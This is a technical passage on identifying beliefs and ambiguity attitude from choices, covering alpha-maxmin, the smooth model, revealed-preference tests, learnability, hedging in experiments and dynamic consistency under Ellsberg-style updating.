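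Additional states can narrow the range of α. Consider an agent with α = 0.75 whose prior set is the earlier triangle, with corners (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), (1/6, 1/2, 1/3) and (1/3, 1/6, 1/2). It values the acts (2, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 1) at about 0.958 each, but their equal mixture at only about 0.896. A maxmin agent never values a mixture of equally good acts below the acts themselves, so the observer can rule out α = 1. No smaller set stretches into this triangle, so α can't be above 0.75. The triangle can stretch only until α falls to 0.625, so the choices place α between 0.625 and 0.75.

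### Updating, and a ranking the agent is sure of

Two representations that imply the same choices now can imply different choices after the agent learns something. Frick and colleagues give an example with three states. One representation has α = 3/4 and priors on the segment from (5/6, 1/12, 1/12) to (1/6, 5/12, 5/12). The other has α = 1 and priors on the segment from (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Before the agent learns anything, both imply the same choices and assign a unit bet on state 1 a value of 1/3.

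Suppose the agent then learns that state 3 is false and updates every prior by Bayes's rule. In the first representation, the probability of state 1 now ranges from 2/7 to 10/11, so the bet is worth about 0.44. In the second, it ranges from 1/2 to 4/5, and the bet is worth 0.5. The original preference therefore doesn't determine how the agent will choose after updating every prior. An observer who assumes that the agent updates this way could use its later choices to tell the two representations apart.

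Frick and colleagues restore uniqueness by adding a second ranking, as Gilboa and colleagues did. This ranking is a Bewley preference, which contains only the comparisons the agent finds uncontroversial. An act f is *more secure* than an act g if, whenever g is uncontroversially at least as good as a sure outcome, so is f. It has *more potential* than g if, whenever a sure outcome is uncontroversially at least as good as f, that outcome is also uncontroversially at least as good as g. Their main axiom requires the agent, when forced to choose, to choose f over g if f is more secure and has more potential.

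This condition, certainty independence and the basic axioms for forced choices all hold if and only if the agent uses α-maxmin with the same u and C as its uncontroversial ranking. C is then unique, and so is α unless C has only one member. Gilboa and colleagues' default to certainty is a stricter condition that forces α to be 1.

For the coin, suppose the agent values the bet on A at 0.4 when forced to choose. It is sure that the bet is at least as good as any guaranteed amount up to 0.3, and that any guaranteed amount of 0.7 or more is at least as good as the bet. So P(A) ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, and α must be 0.75. An experimenter can find out what an agent is sure of by offering it, for a small fee, the option to revise its choice later, as Danan and Ziegelmeyer did with lotteries.

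The observer needs only the part of the uncontroversial ranking that compares acts with at most two outcomes. This part gives the lowest and highest probability of every event, and these determine α. Unless α is 1/2, the forced choices then determine the rest of C. So although bets on events alone could not distinguish the triangle from the hexagon, they are enough when combined with ordinary choices among all acts.

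### Unambiguous preference

Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2002), in *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude*, derive a ranking of this kind from forced choices alone. They call f *unambiguously preferred* to g if

λf + (1 − λ)h ≿ λg + (1 − λ)h

for every act h and every λ greater than 0 and at most 1. No opportunity to hedge or speculate ever reverses such a preference.

The maxmin agent in the coin example prefers a sure 0.5 to the bet on A, but not unambiguously. The preference reverses when each option is mixed equally with the bet on not-A. The bet on A becomes a sure 0.5, while the sure 0.5 becomes an act that yields 0.25 on A and 0.75 on not-A, which the agent values at only 0.45. The agent's preference for a sure 0.6 over the bet on A survives every mixture.

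Ghirardato and colleagues assume all the maxmin axioms except uncertainty aversion. They prove that the unambiguous ranking is the largest part of the agent's preference that satisfies independence, and that it has a Bewley representation with a unique closed convex set of priors. For a maxmin agent, this *revealed set* is the usual set of priors C.

Calculus also gives the revealed set. If I is the function that assigns a value to each profile of utilities, its slope with respect to the utility in a state measures how much the agent would give up for a little more utility in that state. For an expected-utility maximizer, these slopes are the same everywhere and equal the probabilities. For the agent in the coin example, the slope for A is 0.4 at acts that pay more on A and 0.6 at acts that pay more on not-A. With finitely many states, the revealed set is the closed convex hull of all such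 lists of slopes, so in this example the probability of A ranges from 0.4 to 0.6.

An optimist that ranks acts by their highest expected utility over the same interval has the same revealed set, so the set doesn't depend on whether the agent likes or dislikes ambiguity. Ghirardato and colleagues describe that attitude separately. They show that each act's value is a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected utility over the revealed set, and they use the weight on the lowest, which may vary between acts, as an index of caution.

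This does not tell us which of the three agents in the table we are observing, because they all make the same choices. Each has the revealed set 0.4 to 0.6, and the method attributes full caution to each. An agent that has ruled out nothing about the coin but gives some weight to the best case therefore appears to have narrow beliefs and extreme caution. Frick and colleagues note that the revealed set is always contained in the set behind the agent's uncontroversial ranking, and is typically smaller. They also report a result by Eichberger and colleagues that, with finitely many states, α-maxmin can use the revealed set only if α = 0, α = 1 or there is a single prior.

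Ghirardato and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their method assigns a single prior to an agent that knows the odds are unclear but ignores this. It assigns too large a set of priors to an agent that violates independence even at known odds, as many people do in experiments, because it attributes every violation to ambiguity. They suggest that readers who object to calling the set "perceived ambiguity" may want another name for it.

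In *A more robust definition of multiple priors* (2010), Ghirardato and Siniscalchi define the relevant priors as those needed to explain behaviour, whatever the agent truly believes. They contrast this with the approach of Klaus Nehring, who starts with an agent's beliefs about likelihood and asks how the revealed set of priors relates to them.

The size of the revealed set can be misleading, as an example in *Ambiguity in the Small and in the Large* (Ghirardato and Siniscalchi, 2012) shows. With two states, an agent ranks acts by either the average utility at even odds or the worst utility plus a small bonus ε, whichever is larger. If an act's two utilities differ by at least 2ε, the agent uses even odds. If they differ by less, so that the act is closer to certainty, it considers only the worst case. The revealed set contains every possible prior, even though the agent uses even odds for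 almost all its evaluations when ε is small.

### Separating beliefs from caution with a second layer

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, give beliefs and caution separate parts in the formula:

V(f) = Σ_P μ(P) · φ(Σₛ P(s) · u(f(s))).

Here μ(P) is the agent's probability that P is the right prior. The increasing function φ transforms the expected utility under each prior, and the agent is ambiguity-averse if φ is concave. If φ is a straight line, the agent maximizes expected utility under the average prior. As φ becomes more concave, the agent's choices approach maxmin over the priors in the support of μ.

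Suppose again that one of two machines made the coin, giving it a 40% or a 60% chance of heads, and that the agent thinks both machines equally likely. Let φ(x) = −exp(−kx), where a higher k means more caution, and let all utilities lie between 0 and 1.

| Caution k | Certainty equivalent of a unit bet on A, in utility | P(A) in the revealed set |
|---|---|---|
| φ linear | 0.500 | 0.5 only |
| 5 | 0.476 | 0.454 to 0.546 |
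| 20 | 0.434 | 0.404 to 0.596 |
| Limit as k grows | 0.400 | 0.4 to 0.6 |

The information about the machines is the same in every row, but the revealed set grows as the agent becomes more cautious. When the agent holds a bet on A, it gives extra weight to the machine that makes heads less likely. At k = 5 that machine gets 73% of the weight, so the agent trades small amounts of utility as if P(A) were 0.454. Klibanoff, Mukerji and Seo (2014), in *Perceived Ambiguity and Relevant Measures*, object to the revealed set for this reason. A set that describes only what the agent regards as uncertain should not change when the agent merely becomes more cautious.

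To recover μ and φ, the observer needs bets on which prior is right. For the coin, these are bets on which machine made it. If the agent maximizes expected utility in these bets, its choices among them reveal μ and a utility function v, while its choices among lotteries with known odds reveal u. The smooth model assumes that the agent treats an ordinary act as a bet on the machines that pays, for each machine, the act's certainty equivalent under that machine. So φ(x) = v(u⁻¹(x)), and φ is concave when the agent is more averse to risk about the machine than to risk at known odds. Often nobody can verify which prior was right, so Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji suggest using verifiable events that correspond to particular priors, such as which of several experts is best informed.

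Repeated trials can replace bets on the machines. Klibanoff, Mukerji and Seo consider an endless series of trials that the agent treats as interchangeable, so it doesn't care if the trials in a bet are permuted. The agent can then bet on the long-run frequency of heads. Roughly, they call a chance of heads *relevant* if the agent's choices depend on what it gets when the long-run frequency is close to that chance. In the machine example, 0.4 and 0.6 are relevant at every level of caution in the table with finite k, and 0.5 is relevant at none of them. This shows that the agent is sure the coin is unfair, which a single toss could not have shown. Klibanoff and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, making an agent more or less ambiguity-averse never changes which chances are relevant.

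Repeated tosses would also distinguish the three α-maxmin agents, if each thinks the tosses are independent with a fixed chance of heads somewhere in its range. A unit bet that the long-run frequency of heads will be between 0.30 and 0.35 is worth 0 to the agent with α = 1, 0.25 to the agent with α = 0.75 and 0.4 to the agent with α = 0.6. No finite number of tosses settles this bet, so a real test would have to use the frequency over a large number of tosses.

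The smooth model and α-maxmin can also lead to different choices. Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji (2014), in *Discriminating between Models of Ambiguity Attitude*, test this with four types of prospect, B1, B2, R1 and R2. B1 and B2 together have a known probability of one half, as do R1 and R2, but separate unknown processes determine the odds within each pair. Suppose B1 and R1 each have a probability of either 10% or 40%. A bet on B1, a bet on R1 and a fair coin toss between the two bets all have a lowest possible chance of winning of 10% and a highest of 40%, so an α-maxmin agent is indifferent among them. But if one type has a probability of 10% and the other 40%, the coin toss gives a 25% chance of winning, whichever type is more likely. An ambiguity-averse smooth agent that thinks B1 and R1 equally likely to be the 40% type therefore prefers the toss. Among subjects who were sensitive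 to ambiguity, the experiment found more support for the smooth model, and its advantage was greater among those averse to ambiguity.

### Starting from what the agent was told

If the observer knows the agent's information, there is less to infer. In *Attitude toward imprecise information* (Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues, 2008), the agent ranks pairs, each made up of a set of possible probability distributions and an act. The agent is told that the true distribution is in the set. The axioms imply that the agent applies maxmin to its own set of distributions, which depends on the stated set. The agent's choices determine u as usual, and they determine exactly one such set for each stated set.

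With further axioms, the agent's set lies inside the stated set, and a more cautious agent has a larger set. A more specific version shrinks the stated set towards a central point, keeping a fraction ε of its width. If an agent chooses as if P(A) ranged from 0.4 to 0.6 after hearing that it is between 0.3 and 0.7, then ε = 0.5. If the agent had instead heard nothing about the coin, the stated range would be 0 to 1, and the same choices would mean ε = 0.2.

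Gajdos and colleagues argue that the smooth model separates information from attitude only if one also assumes that the agent's revealed beliefs match the information it has. Their own approach makes the information part of the choice, so an experimenter can vary that information and observe the response, but this works only if the agent accepts the information it is given.

### Utility that depends on the state

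Even for an expected-utility maximizer, the beliefs recovered from choices depend on an assumption about its values. Let P(s) be the probability of state s and u(x, s) the utility of outcome x in that state. Suppose we multiply the utilities in each state by a positive factor k(s), divide the state's probability by k(s), and then divide all the new probabilities by their total T so that they add up to 1. Each term P(s) · u(x, s) is then divided by T, so every act's expected utility is also divided by T and the ranking of acts stays the same.

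In Robert Aumann's objection to Savage, a man's wife needs a dangerous operation. If he gives her an even chance of surviving, values money linearly, and would get half as much from each dollar if she died, then a bet that pays x dollars if she survives and y dollars if she dies is worth 0.5x + 0.25y to him. He is therefore indifferent between 100 dollars if she survives and a lottery with a known 2/3 chance of paying 100 dollars whether or not she survives. An observer who assumes that money has the same value to him in both states concludes that he gives her a 2/3 chance of surviving.

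A third observer could claim that he gives her a 90% chance of surviving and that money would be worth 4.5 times as much to him if she died, perhaps because of debts. All three accounts fit every choice he could make between money bets. The axioms don't determine which account is right. He prefers more money to less in both states, as monotonicity requires, but that axiom doesn't limit how large the differences in utility are.

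Rescaling a whole prior set is harder. Suppose we redescribe the maxmin agent by doubling the utilities on A and halving every prior's probability of A. The prior (0.4, 0.6) becomes (0.2, 0.6), with a total of 0.8, while (0.6, 0.4) becomes (0.3, 0.4), with a total of 0.7. The totals differ because a prior that gives A more probability loses more when that probability is halved. These unequal measures reproduce the agent's choices. But dividing each measure by its own total changes the lowest value and can change which measure gives it. After the division, the bet on A would be worth 0.5 and the bet on not-A about 0.57, although the agent finds them equally good.

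The correction factors a and b for the two states must satisfy 0.4a + 0.6b = 1 and 0.6a + 0.4b = 1 to turn every measure into a probability without changing the choices. The only solution is a = b = 1, so this agent has no other maxmin representation with probabilities and rescaled utilities, unless each prior has its own utility scale. If there are more states than independent priors in C, the equations don't determine all the factors.

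This gives the observer only limited protection. Suppose the husband considers survival probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6, still values money half as much if his wife dies, and cares far more about her survival than about any sum at stake. The lowest survival probability is then the worst case whatever he bets. His choices give money a weight of 0.4 if she lives and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 if she dies, so he looks like an expected-utility maximizer who gives her a 4/7 chance of surviving. The observer cannot tell from his bets that he considers a range of probabilities or that his utility depends on the state.

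### Two remedies for state-dependent utility

Jacques Drèze, in work that began in 1961, used the fact that agents can sometimes influence which state occurs. Suppose an agent can secretly, and at no cost, make P(A) either 0.5 or 0.7, and money is worth half as much to the agent on not-A as on A. An act that pays x on A and y on not-A is then worth the larger of 0.5x + 0.25y and 0.7x + 0.15y. The observer can recover both pairs of weights, up to a common scale, from choices among acts. To turn the weights into probabilities, the observer multiplies those on A by a and those on not-A by b. Each pair of probabilities must sum to 1, so 0.5a + 0.25b = 1 and 0.7a + 0.15b = 1. The solution is a = 1 and b = 2, which shows that money is worth half as much on not-A. An agent without influence would supply only one equation, which many pairs of factors satisfy.

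An observer can tell whether the agent has such influence by checking whether it values a gamble more when the gamble is settled before it acts. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent gets a unit bet on A or one on not-A. If the coin is tossed before the agent acts, the agent can adjust its behaviour to the bet it holds, and the gamble is worth 0.475. If the coin is tossed afterwards, the gamble is worth only 0.425. Anscombe and Aumann assumed that agents don't care about this order, so Drèze had to drop that assumption to allow for influence. How much the observer can identify depends on how far the agent's influence reaches, and some events, such as tomorrow's rain, are beyond it.

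In 1983, Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed supplementing observed choices with hypothetical choices under stated probabilities. The observer asks the husband to imagine an operation that exactly half of patients survive. If he would then be indifferent between 100 dollars paid if she survives and 200 dollars paid if she dies, money is worth half as much to him if she dies. In his actual bets, he also treats one dollar paid if she survives as worth two paid if she dies. The difference in the value of money fully accounts for that ratio, so his actual probability of survival is 1/2. The method assumes that how much he values money in each state is the same in the imagined case as in the real one. It also relies on answers about situations he does not face, which many economists trust less than real choices.

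The table lists the extra data that each method needs, and the main assumption behind it.

| What the observer wants to separate | Extra data | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The weight α and the prior set C | Comparisons that the agent finds uncontroversial | They use the same priors and utility as its forced choices |
| Beliefs about priors (μ) and caution (φ) | Bets on which prior is right | The agent maximizes expected utility in these bets |
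| The chances an agent thinks possible and its caution | Bets on long-run frequencies | The agent treats the trials as interchangeable |
| Information and the agent's response to it | Choices under several known sets of distributions | The agent accepts the information |
| Probability and state-dependent utility | Choices when the agent can influence the state | Its influence is wide enough |
| Probability and state-dependent utility, without influence | Hypothetical choices at stated probabilities | Utility in each state is the same as in real choices |

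## Testing and recovering the models from finite choices

The methods so far assume that the observer can find exact points of indifference and ask as many questions as needed. With a finite record of choices, the observer can still test whether some agent of a given kind could have made them. Estimating the agent's utility and priors is harder, because very different agents may fit the same record perfectly.

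### Afriat's theorem

Economists often test these theories on purchases, because a buyer turns down everything else it could have afforded. Suppose an agent has 10 points to spend on tickets. An A ticket pays 1 dollar if the untested coin lands heads, and a not-A ticket pays 1 dollar if it lands tails. The agent shops twice, at different prices.

| Price of an A ticket | Price of a not-A ticket | Tickets bought (A, not-A) | Cost of the other row's tickets |
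|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | (2, 4) | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | (4, 2) | 8 |

Each time, the agent could have bought the other row's tickets and had 2 points left to buy more. If it ranks portfolios by a value V that rises with every payoff, the first purchase implies V(2, 4) > V(4, 2) and the second implies the reverse, so no such V exists.

A purchase is *directly revealed preferred* to any portfolio that cost no more at the same prices, and strictly so if that portfolio cost less. The *generalized axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, rules out cycles of such comparisons in which at least one is strict. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite record of purchases is consistent with maximizing some continuous, increasing V if and only if it satisfies GARP. If there is such a V, there is also a concave one, so no finite record of this kind can show that an agent's V is not concave.

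Real records usually contain a few cycles, so economists measure how serious they are. For Afriat's *critical cost-efficiency index*, they count a portfolio as affordable only if it cost at most a fraction e of the budget. The index is the largest e at which the violations disappear. In the example it is 0.8, because at that level the agent could only just afford the other tickets, so neither comparison is strict. One can read this as the agent wasting up to 20% of its budget through inconsistency.

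### Extending the test to expected utility and maxmin

Expected utility also requires V to be a probability-weighted sum of utilities. For given probabilities, each purchase must have at least as high an expected utility as every other affordable portfolio. This imposes infinitely many conditions, but in 2020 Matthew Polisson, John Quah and Ludovic Renou showed that the observer needs to check only portfolios whose payoffs are zero or appear somewhere in the record. This leaves finitely many linear inequalities in the unknown values of u, which a computer can solve. The method does not assume that the agent is risk-averse.

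Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published a test in 2015 for risk-averse agents whose probabilities are unknown. Such an agent buys payoffs until P(s) · u′(x(s)) is proportional to the price in every state s, where u′ is the utility of a little more money. Compare a purchase x at prices p with a purchase y at prices q. For any two states s and t, the unknown probabilities cancel:

[u′(x(s)) / u′(x(t))] · [u′(y(t)) / u′(y(s))] = [p(s) / p(t)] · [q(t) / q(s)].

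Suppose x pays more than y in state s and less in state t. Because u′ falls as the payoff rises, the left side is at most 1, so the price of s relative to t must have been no higher when the agent bought x than when it bought y. Echenique and Saito's axiom extends this condition to longer chains of purchases, and a record satisfies the axiom exactly when some probabilities and concave u fit the record.

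A maxmin agent may use a different prior for each purchase because the worst-case prior depends on what it holds. The observer therefore looks for a utility function and one prior per purchase that meet two conditions. Each purchase must maximize expected utility under its own prior, and none of the other priors may give that purchase a lower expected utility. A maxmin agent with these priors would have made every purchase, because it values each purchase at its expected utility under that purchase's own prior and any affordable alternative at no more than the alternative's expected utility under the same prior. For a variational agent, the observer also assigns each prior a penalty. Ralph Bayer and colleagues derived tests for variational preferences in 2013, with maxmin as a special case.

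*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) describes a portfolio version of Ellsberg's urn. State 2 has a known probability of 1/3, and states 1 and 3 share the remaining 2/3 in an unknown proportion. The numerical case below uses a budget of 120.

| Prices in states 1, 2 and 3 | Payoffs bought | Cost of the other row's payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | (20, 30, 10) | 150 |
| 4, 2, 1 | (10, 30, 20) | 150 |

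Neither purchase was affordable when the agent made the other, so the record satisfies GARP. But in the first row the agent could have bought (30, 20, 10) for only 110. Turning that down is consistent with expected utility only if state 1 has a probability below 1/3. By the same argument, the second row requires state 3 to have a probability below 1/3, so the two probabilities can't add up to the required 2/3.

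A maxmin agent could make both purchases. Suppose its probability for state 1 ranges from 1/6 to 1/2, and its marginal utility is 4 per dollar at a payoff of 10 dollars and 3 per dollar at 20 or 30. In the first row, its worst prior is (1/6, 1/3, 1/2), and the last point spent on any state adds 0.5 to expected utility, so it can't gain by moving points between states. The test depends on the known probability, because without it the record would also fit an expected-utility agent with probabilities (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) and a more sharply curved u.

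### An experiment with 154 people

Dembo and colleagues applied such tests to data that David Ahn and colleagues published in 2014. Each of 154 subjects made 50 purchases at randomly drawn prices, with the same three states and information about their probabilities as in the example. Dembo and colleagues compared these subjects with 168 people who faced the same kind of task but knew that each state had a probability of 1/3.

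Only 20 of the 154 subjects (13.0%) were perfectly consistent with maximizing any increasing utility, and none were perfectly consistent with expected utility. Most of the inconsistencies were cheap, however. The median subject's record contained 10 cycles, and shrinking the budgets by 3.6% was enough to remove them. Dembo and colleagues therefore computed a cost-efficiency score for each of several theories:

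- *Expected utility* with a probability of 1/3 for every state. Other single priors did not fit noticeably better.
- *Probabilistic sophistication*, which also gives every state a probability of 1/3 but doesn't require the agent to average utilities. The agent must only prefer one portfolio to another whenever it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every payoff level, and a better chance of reaching some.
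- A *kinked* model, with the value ⅔ · w · u(lower) + ⅓ · u(x₂) + ⅔ · (1 − w) · u(higher). Here x₂ is the payoff in state 2, "lower" and "higher" are the smaller and larger of the payoffs in the other two states, and w is the weight on the smaller one.
- The *multiple-prior class*, which contains every increasing utility that treats states 1 and 3 alike and respects the known probabilities. Because it includes the other three theories as well as symmetric versions of the smooth model, its score is an upper limit for all of them.

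The table shows the percentage of subjects whose score exceeded each threshold.

| Theory | Above 0.85 | Above 0.9 | Above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 53.9% | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| Kinked model | 70.8% | 39.6% | 15.6% |
| Probabilistic sophistication | 66.2% | 44.8% | 22.1% |
| Better of the kinked model and probabilistic sophistication | 74.0% | 50.0% | 23.4% |
| Multiple-prior class | 83.1% | 68.2% | 38.3% |

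The kinked model fitted 66 subjects better (42.9%), probabilistic sophistication fitted 69 better (44.8%), and the two tied for the other 19. So for almost half the subjects, departures from expected utility had more to do with how they treat probabilities in general than with ambiguity.

One of the clearest cases of ambiguity aversion was a subject who nearly always bought equal payoffs in states 1 and 3, which avoided any exposure to the unknown proportion. The subject's choices scored 0.943 for consistency with maximizing some increasing utility function, but only 0.660 for consistency with expected utility. The score rose to 0.852 under the kinked model and could not exceed 0.928 under any multiple-prior model.

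When w is at least 1/2, the kinked model is the same as maxmin over probabilities of state 1 between ⅔ · (1 − w) and ⅔ · w. The best-fitting w was typically just above 1/2 and almost always below 0.65, which would make the range no wider than about 0.23 to 0.43. Maxmin over every possible proportion (w near 1) fitted badly, and its average score was only about 0.62 to 0.65. As with other α-maxmin models, we can't tell from the purchases whether a subject had a narrow range of priors or a wide range and less caution.

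More flexible theories always score at least as well, so a higher score alone is weak evidence for them. Dembo and colleagues therefore simulated subjects who chose at random but were as consistent with probabilistic sophistication as the real ones. Allowing multiple priors raised the real subjects' scores more than the simulated subjects' scores, which suggests that many of the real subjects' departures from probabilistic sophistication were systematic. This check covers the multiple-prior class as a whole. The rise from 28.6% to 50.0% is harder to interpret because it comes from picking the better of two models separately for each person.

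Scores for expected utility were statistically indistinguishable between the experiments with known probabilities and with ambiguity, so ambiguity did not make people noticeably less consistent with expected utility. When the probabilities were known, a more general theory of risk could explain little of the inconsistency. Under ambiguity, however, the multiple-prior class could account for more than half of the shortfall from a perfect expected-utility score for 80 of the 154 subjects.

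### Questionnaires that a theory cannot fail

A good fit is impressive only if the theory could have failed. In *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, Basu and Echenique (2020) imagine a theorist who can't change a subject's answers but can choose the questions. She might find a set of questions for which her theory fits every possible combination of answers. The size of the largest such set is the theory's *Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension*, or VC dimension. A sceptical reader should ask for more questions than that. The results below assume payoffs are already in utility. If the utility function u were unknown, the VC dimensions would be higher.

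For expected utility with n states, Basu and Echenique put the limit at n, although a direct count gives n − 1. The possible probabilities form a set of dimension n − 1, which n questions can divide into at most 2ⁿ − 1 regions, so at least one of the 2ⁿ possible patterns of answers fits no probability. Either way, the limit grows linearly with the number of states. For the untested coin, two questions can refute expected utility, because no single probability fits an agent that strictly prefers a sure 0.45 to a unit bet on either side.

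In Schmeidler's earlier theory, which represents beliefs by one number per event, the limit grows exponentially with the number of states. It is over 250 with 10 states and over 180,000 with 20. For maxmin, the limit is 2 with two states, but there is no limit with three or more.

A version of their proof for maxmin goes as follows. Each question offers a sure 0 or an act that yields

(s, 1 − s², −s(1 − s))

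in the three states, with a different s between 0 and 1 in each question. Suppose the agent refuses the act with s = r. The observer can explain this refusal with a prior whose three probabilities are proportional to

(1 − r)² − ε, r² − ε and 1 + r² − ε,

for a small positive ε. Under this prior, the expected utility of the act with any other s is proportional to (s − r)² − ε. This is negative at s = r, but positive for every other act in the questionnaire if ε is small enough. The observer adds one such prior for each refusal. A maxmin agent with all these priors refuses exactly those acts and accepts the rest. If the agent refuses nothing, a single prior that makes state 2 certain will do. So any pattern of answers to a million such questions fits maxmin.

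Other questionnaires can refute maxmin in only three answers. An agent violates the theory if it accepts two acts over a sure 0 but refuses their equal mixture. The number of questions is therefore a poor guide to how severely they test maxmin, and the observer has to look at the questions themselves. Limiting the number of corners the prior set can have would also make the VC dimension finite.

### When more choices lead to the right answer

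The same flexibility makes prediction difficult. After a thousand answers about acts on that curve, an observer who knows only that the agent follows maxmin still can't rule out either answer to the next question. Basu and Echenique call a theory *learnable* if some fixed number of randomly drawn questions is enough to make prediction errors rare for every agent in the class, whatever distribution the questions are drawn from. A theory is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite, and the VC dimension of maxmin with three or more states is infinite, so it isn't learnable.

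Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, ask for less. They want the observer's estimate to approach the agent's true preference eventually, without a deadline that applies to every agent and every way of drawing questions. In their basic result, the observer picks any preference from a given class that fits the choices so far. The estimates converge to the true preference under three main conditions:

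- The questions use options arbitrarily close to every possible option, and eventually compare every pair of the options used.
- The preferences in the class are *locally strict*. Whenever f is at least as good as g, there are options very close to f and g for which the preference is strict. Without some such condition, total indifference would fit any record.
- The class is *closed*, meaning that it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members.

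An example shows why the class must be closed. An agent choosing among numbers from 0 to 1 always prefers larger ones, but no question includes 0. A rival preference ranks 0 equal to 1, falls steeply to its lowest point at 1/k, and then rises. For any finite record of choices, a rival with a large enough k fits perfectly. As k grows, the rivals approach a preference that ranks 0 as high as any other number, so the observer ends up ranking 0 incorrectly. If the options are amounts of money and the observer knows that the agent prefers more, the observer can rule out these rivals.

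An observer can recover the ranking without recovering the utility. *Recovering utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) gives the example of an observer who has the right ranking but represents it with flatter and flatter utility functions. Each function represents the ranking correctly, yet they approach a constant, which represents an agent that is indifferent to everything. Fixing u at 0 for the smallest amount of money and at 1 for the largest solves this problem. If the estimated rankings then converge to the true one, the estimates of u and of the function that combines the utilities in different states into a value also converge to the true functions.

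For a maxmin agent, that function determines the prior set, so agents with similar preferences have similar prior sets. For a variational agent, it determines only the smallest and largest valid costs, because u now lies between 0 and 1. Chambers and colleagues also show that a suitable sequence of finite experiments makes the rankings converge. For this result, the agents must have continuous preferences and never prefer an act whose lottery is worse in every state, and the observer must be able to see when an agent is indifferent.

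The 2019 paper also allows for mistakes. The agent must be more likely to choose the better option than the worse one, but its error rate can vary from question to question in ways the observer doesn't know. The observer picks the preference in the class that contradicts the fewest of the agent's choices. If the questions are random and cover all options, and exact indifference has probability zero, this estimate also converges to the true preference. Unlike the exponential model of noisy choice, this method requires no assumption about how mistakes depend on differences in value.

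Convergence can be slow. For classes with a finite VC dimension, Chambers and colleagues bound the error in a value function estimated from noisy choices. With three states and a limit on how steep the value function can be, the bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/6), where n is the number of choices. Halving the guaranteed error therefore takes 64 times as many choices, although the actual error may fall faster. The bound does not apply to unrestricted maxmin with three or more states, where the VC dimension is infinite.

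### Hedging across questions

All these tests assume that the agent treats each question separately. Experimenters usually ask many questions and pay for one at random, which lets a cautious agent hedge.

The same maxmin agent, with u(x) = x and P(A) between 0.4 and 0.6, now faces two questions. The first is a choice between 0.45 for sure and a unit bet on A, and the second replaces A with not-A. A fair coin will decide which answer counts. If the agent considers each question separately, it takes the sure amount both times, because each bet is worth only 0.4. But it could also treat its two answers as a single plan.

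| Answers | Expected utility if A | Expected utility if not-A | Maxmin value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure amount in both | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Bet on A, then the sure amount | 0.725 | 0.225 | 0.425 |
| Sure amount, then the bet on not-A | 0.225 | 0.725 | 0.425 |
| Both bets | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Taking both bets amounts to an equal mixture of the two, which is a complete hedge, so this agent bets twice. Raising the sure amount in both questions doesn't reveal its caution, because it keeps betting until the sure amount reaches 0.5, just as an expected-utility maximizer with P(A) = 0.5 would. The observer would wrongly conclude that the agent attaches a single probability to the coin.

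Sophie Bade's 2015 paper is one of several theoretical analyses of this problem. The hedge works only if the agent averages over the random draw within each state, as in Anscombe and Aumann's mixtures. If the agent instead pictures the draw happening first, it expects to hold one bet or the other, each worth 0.4, and prefers the sure amounts.

Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022), in *Randomize at your Own Risk*, found that about half of their ambiguity-averse subjects combined their choices into one problem, and the rest considered each choice separately. According to Dembo and colleagues, random payment roughly halved the ambiguity aversion measured in that experiment. An observer can't correct for this by doubling everyone's measured aversion, because only some subjects hedge.

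An agent paid for every question can still hedge, because the two bets together pay 1 for certain, while the two sure amounts together pay 0.9. Asking each agent only one question removes the hedge, but the observer then needs many agents with the same preferences to build a useful record.

The portfolio experiment also paid subjects for one randomly chosen round. Dembo and colleagues argue that hedging across rounds is much less of a concern there, because subjects saw 50 different budgets in sequence and did not know the later prices. Subjects could still hedge within a round by buying equal payoffs in states 1 and 3, and the tests for ambiguity aversion rely on that kind of hedging.

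## Sequential choice, updating and infra-Bayesian agents

Most of the behaviour an observer can record is sequential, meaning that an agent chooses, learns something and chooses again. An expected-utility maximizer that updates its probability by Bayes's rule follows the plan it preferred in advance, so its plans and its later choices reveal the same beliefs. A maxmin agent that applies Bayes's rule to each of its priors may instead abandon its plan.

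### A plan that reverses

Suppose a maxmin agent faces Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. The agent considers every number of black balls from 15 to 45 possible. Each winning bet yields 1 unit of utility. Someone draws a ball and announces whether it is yellow before revealing its colour.

| Bet | Value before the announcement | Value after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
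| Red or yellow | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Before the announcement, "black or yellow" has a known 2/3 chance of winning, while "red or yellow" may win only half the time. After hearing "not yellow", the agent updates each prior. If there are 15 black balls, 30 of the 45 balls that could have been drawn are red, and if there are 45 black balls, 30 of 75 are red. The chance of red therefore ranges from 2/5 to 2/3, and that of black from 1/3 to 3/5. The agent now prefers red because yellow, which hedged the bet on black, can no longer occur.

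If the ball is yellow, both bets win. So the agent finds "red or yellow" at least as good after either announcement and strictly better after one of them, yet it initially preferred "black or yellow". This violates *dynamic consistency*, which requires an agent to prefer one act to another now if it would find that act at least as good whatever it learns next, and strictly better after something it might learn.

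### Rectangular prior sets

Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, assume that an agent's preferences satisfy Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin axioms at every point in time, and that it always ranks lotteries with known odds the same way. They show that such an agent is dynamically consistent if and only if it updates every prior by Bayes's rule and its prior set is *rectangular*. A set is rectangular if the agent can take the probabilities of the next announcement from one prior, combine them with what any other priors imply after each announcement, and always get a prior in the set. The rectangular set is unique, and utility is unique up to scale and zero point.

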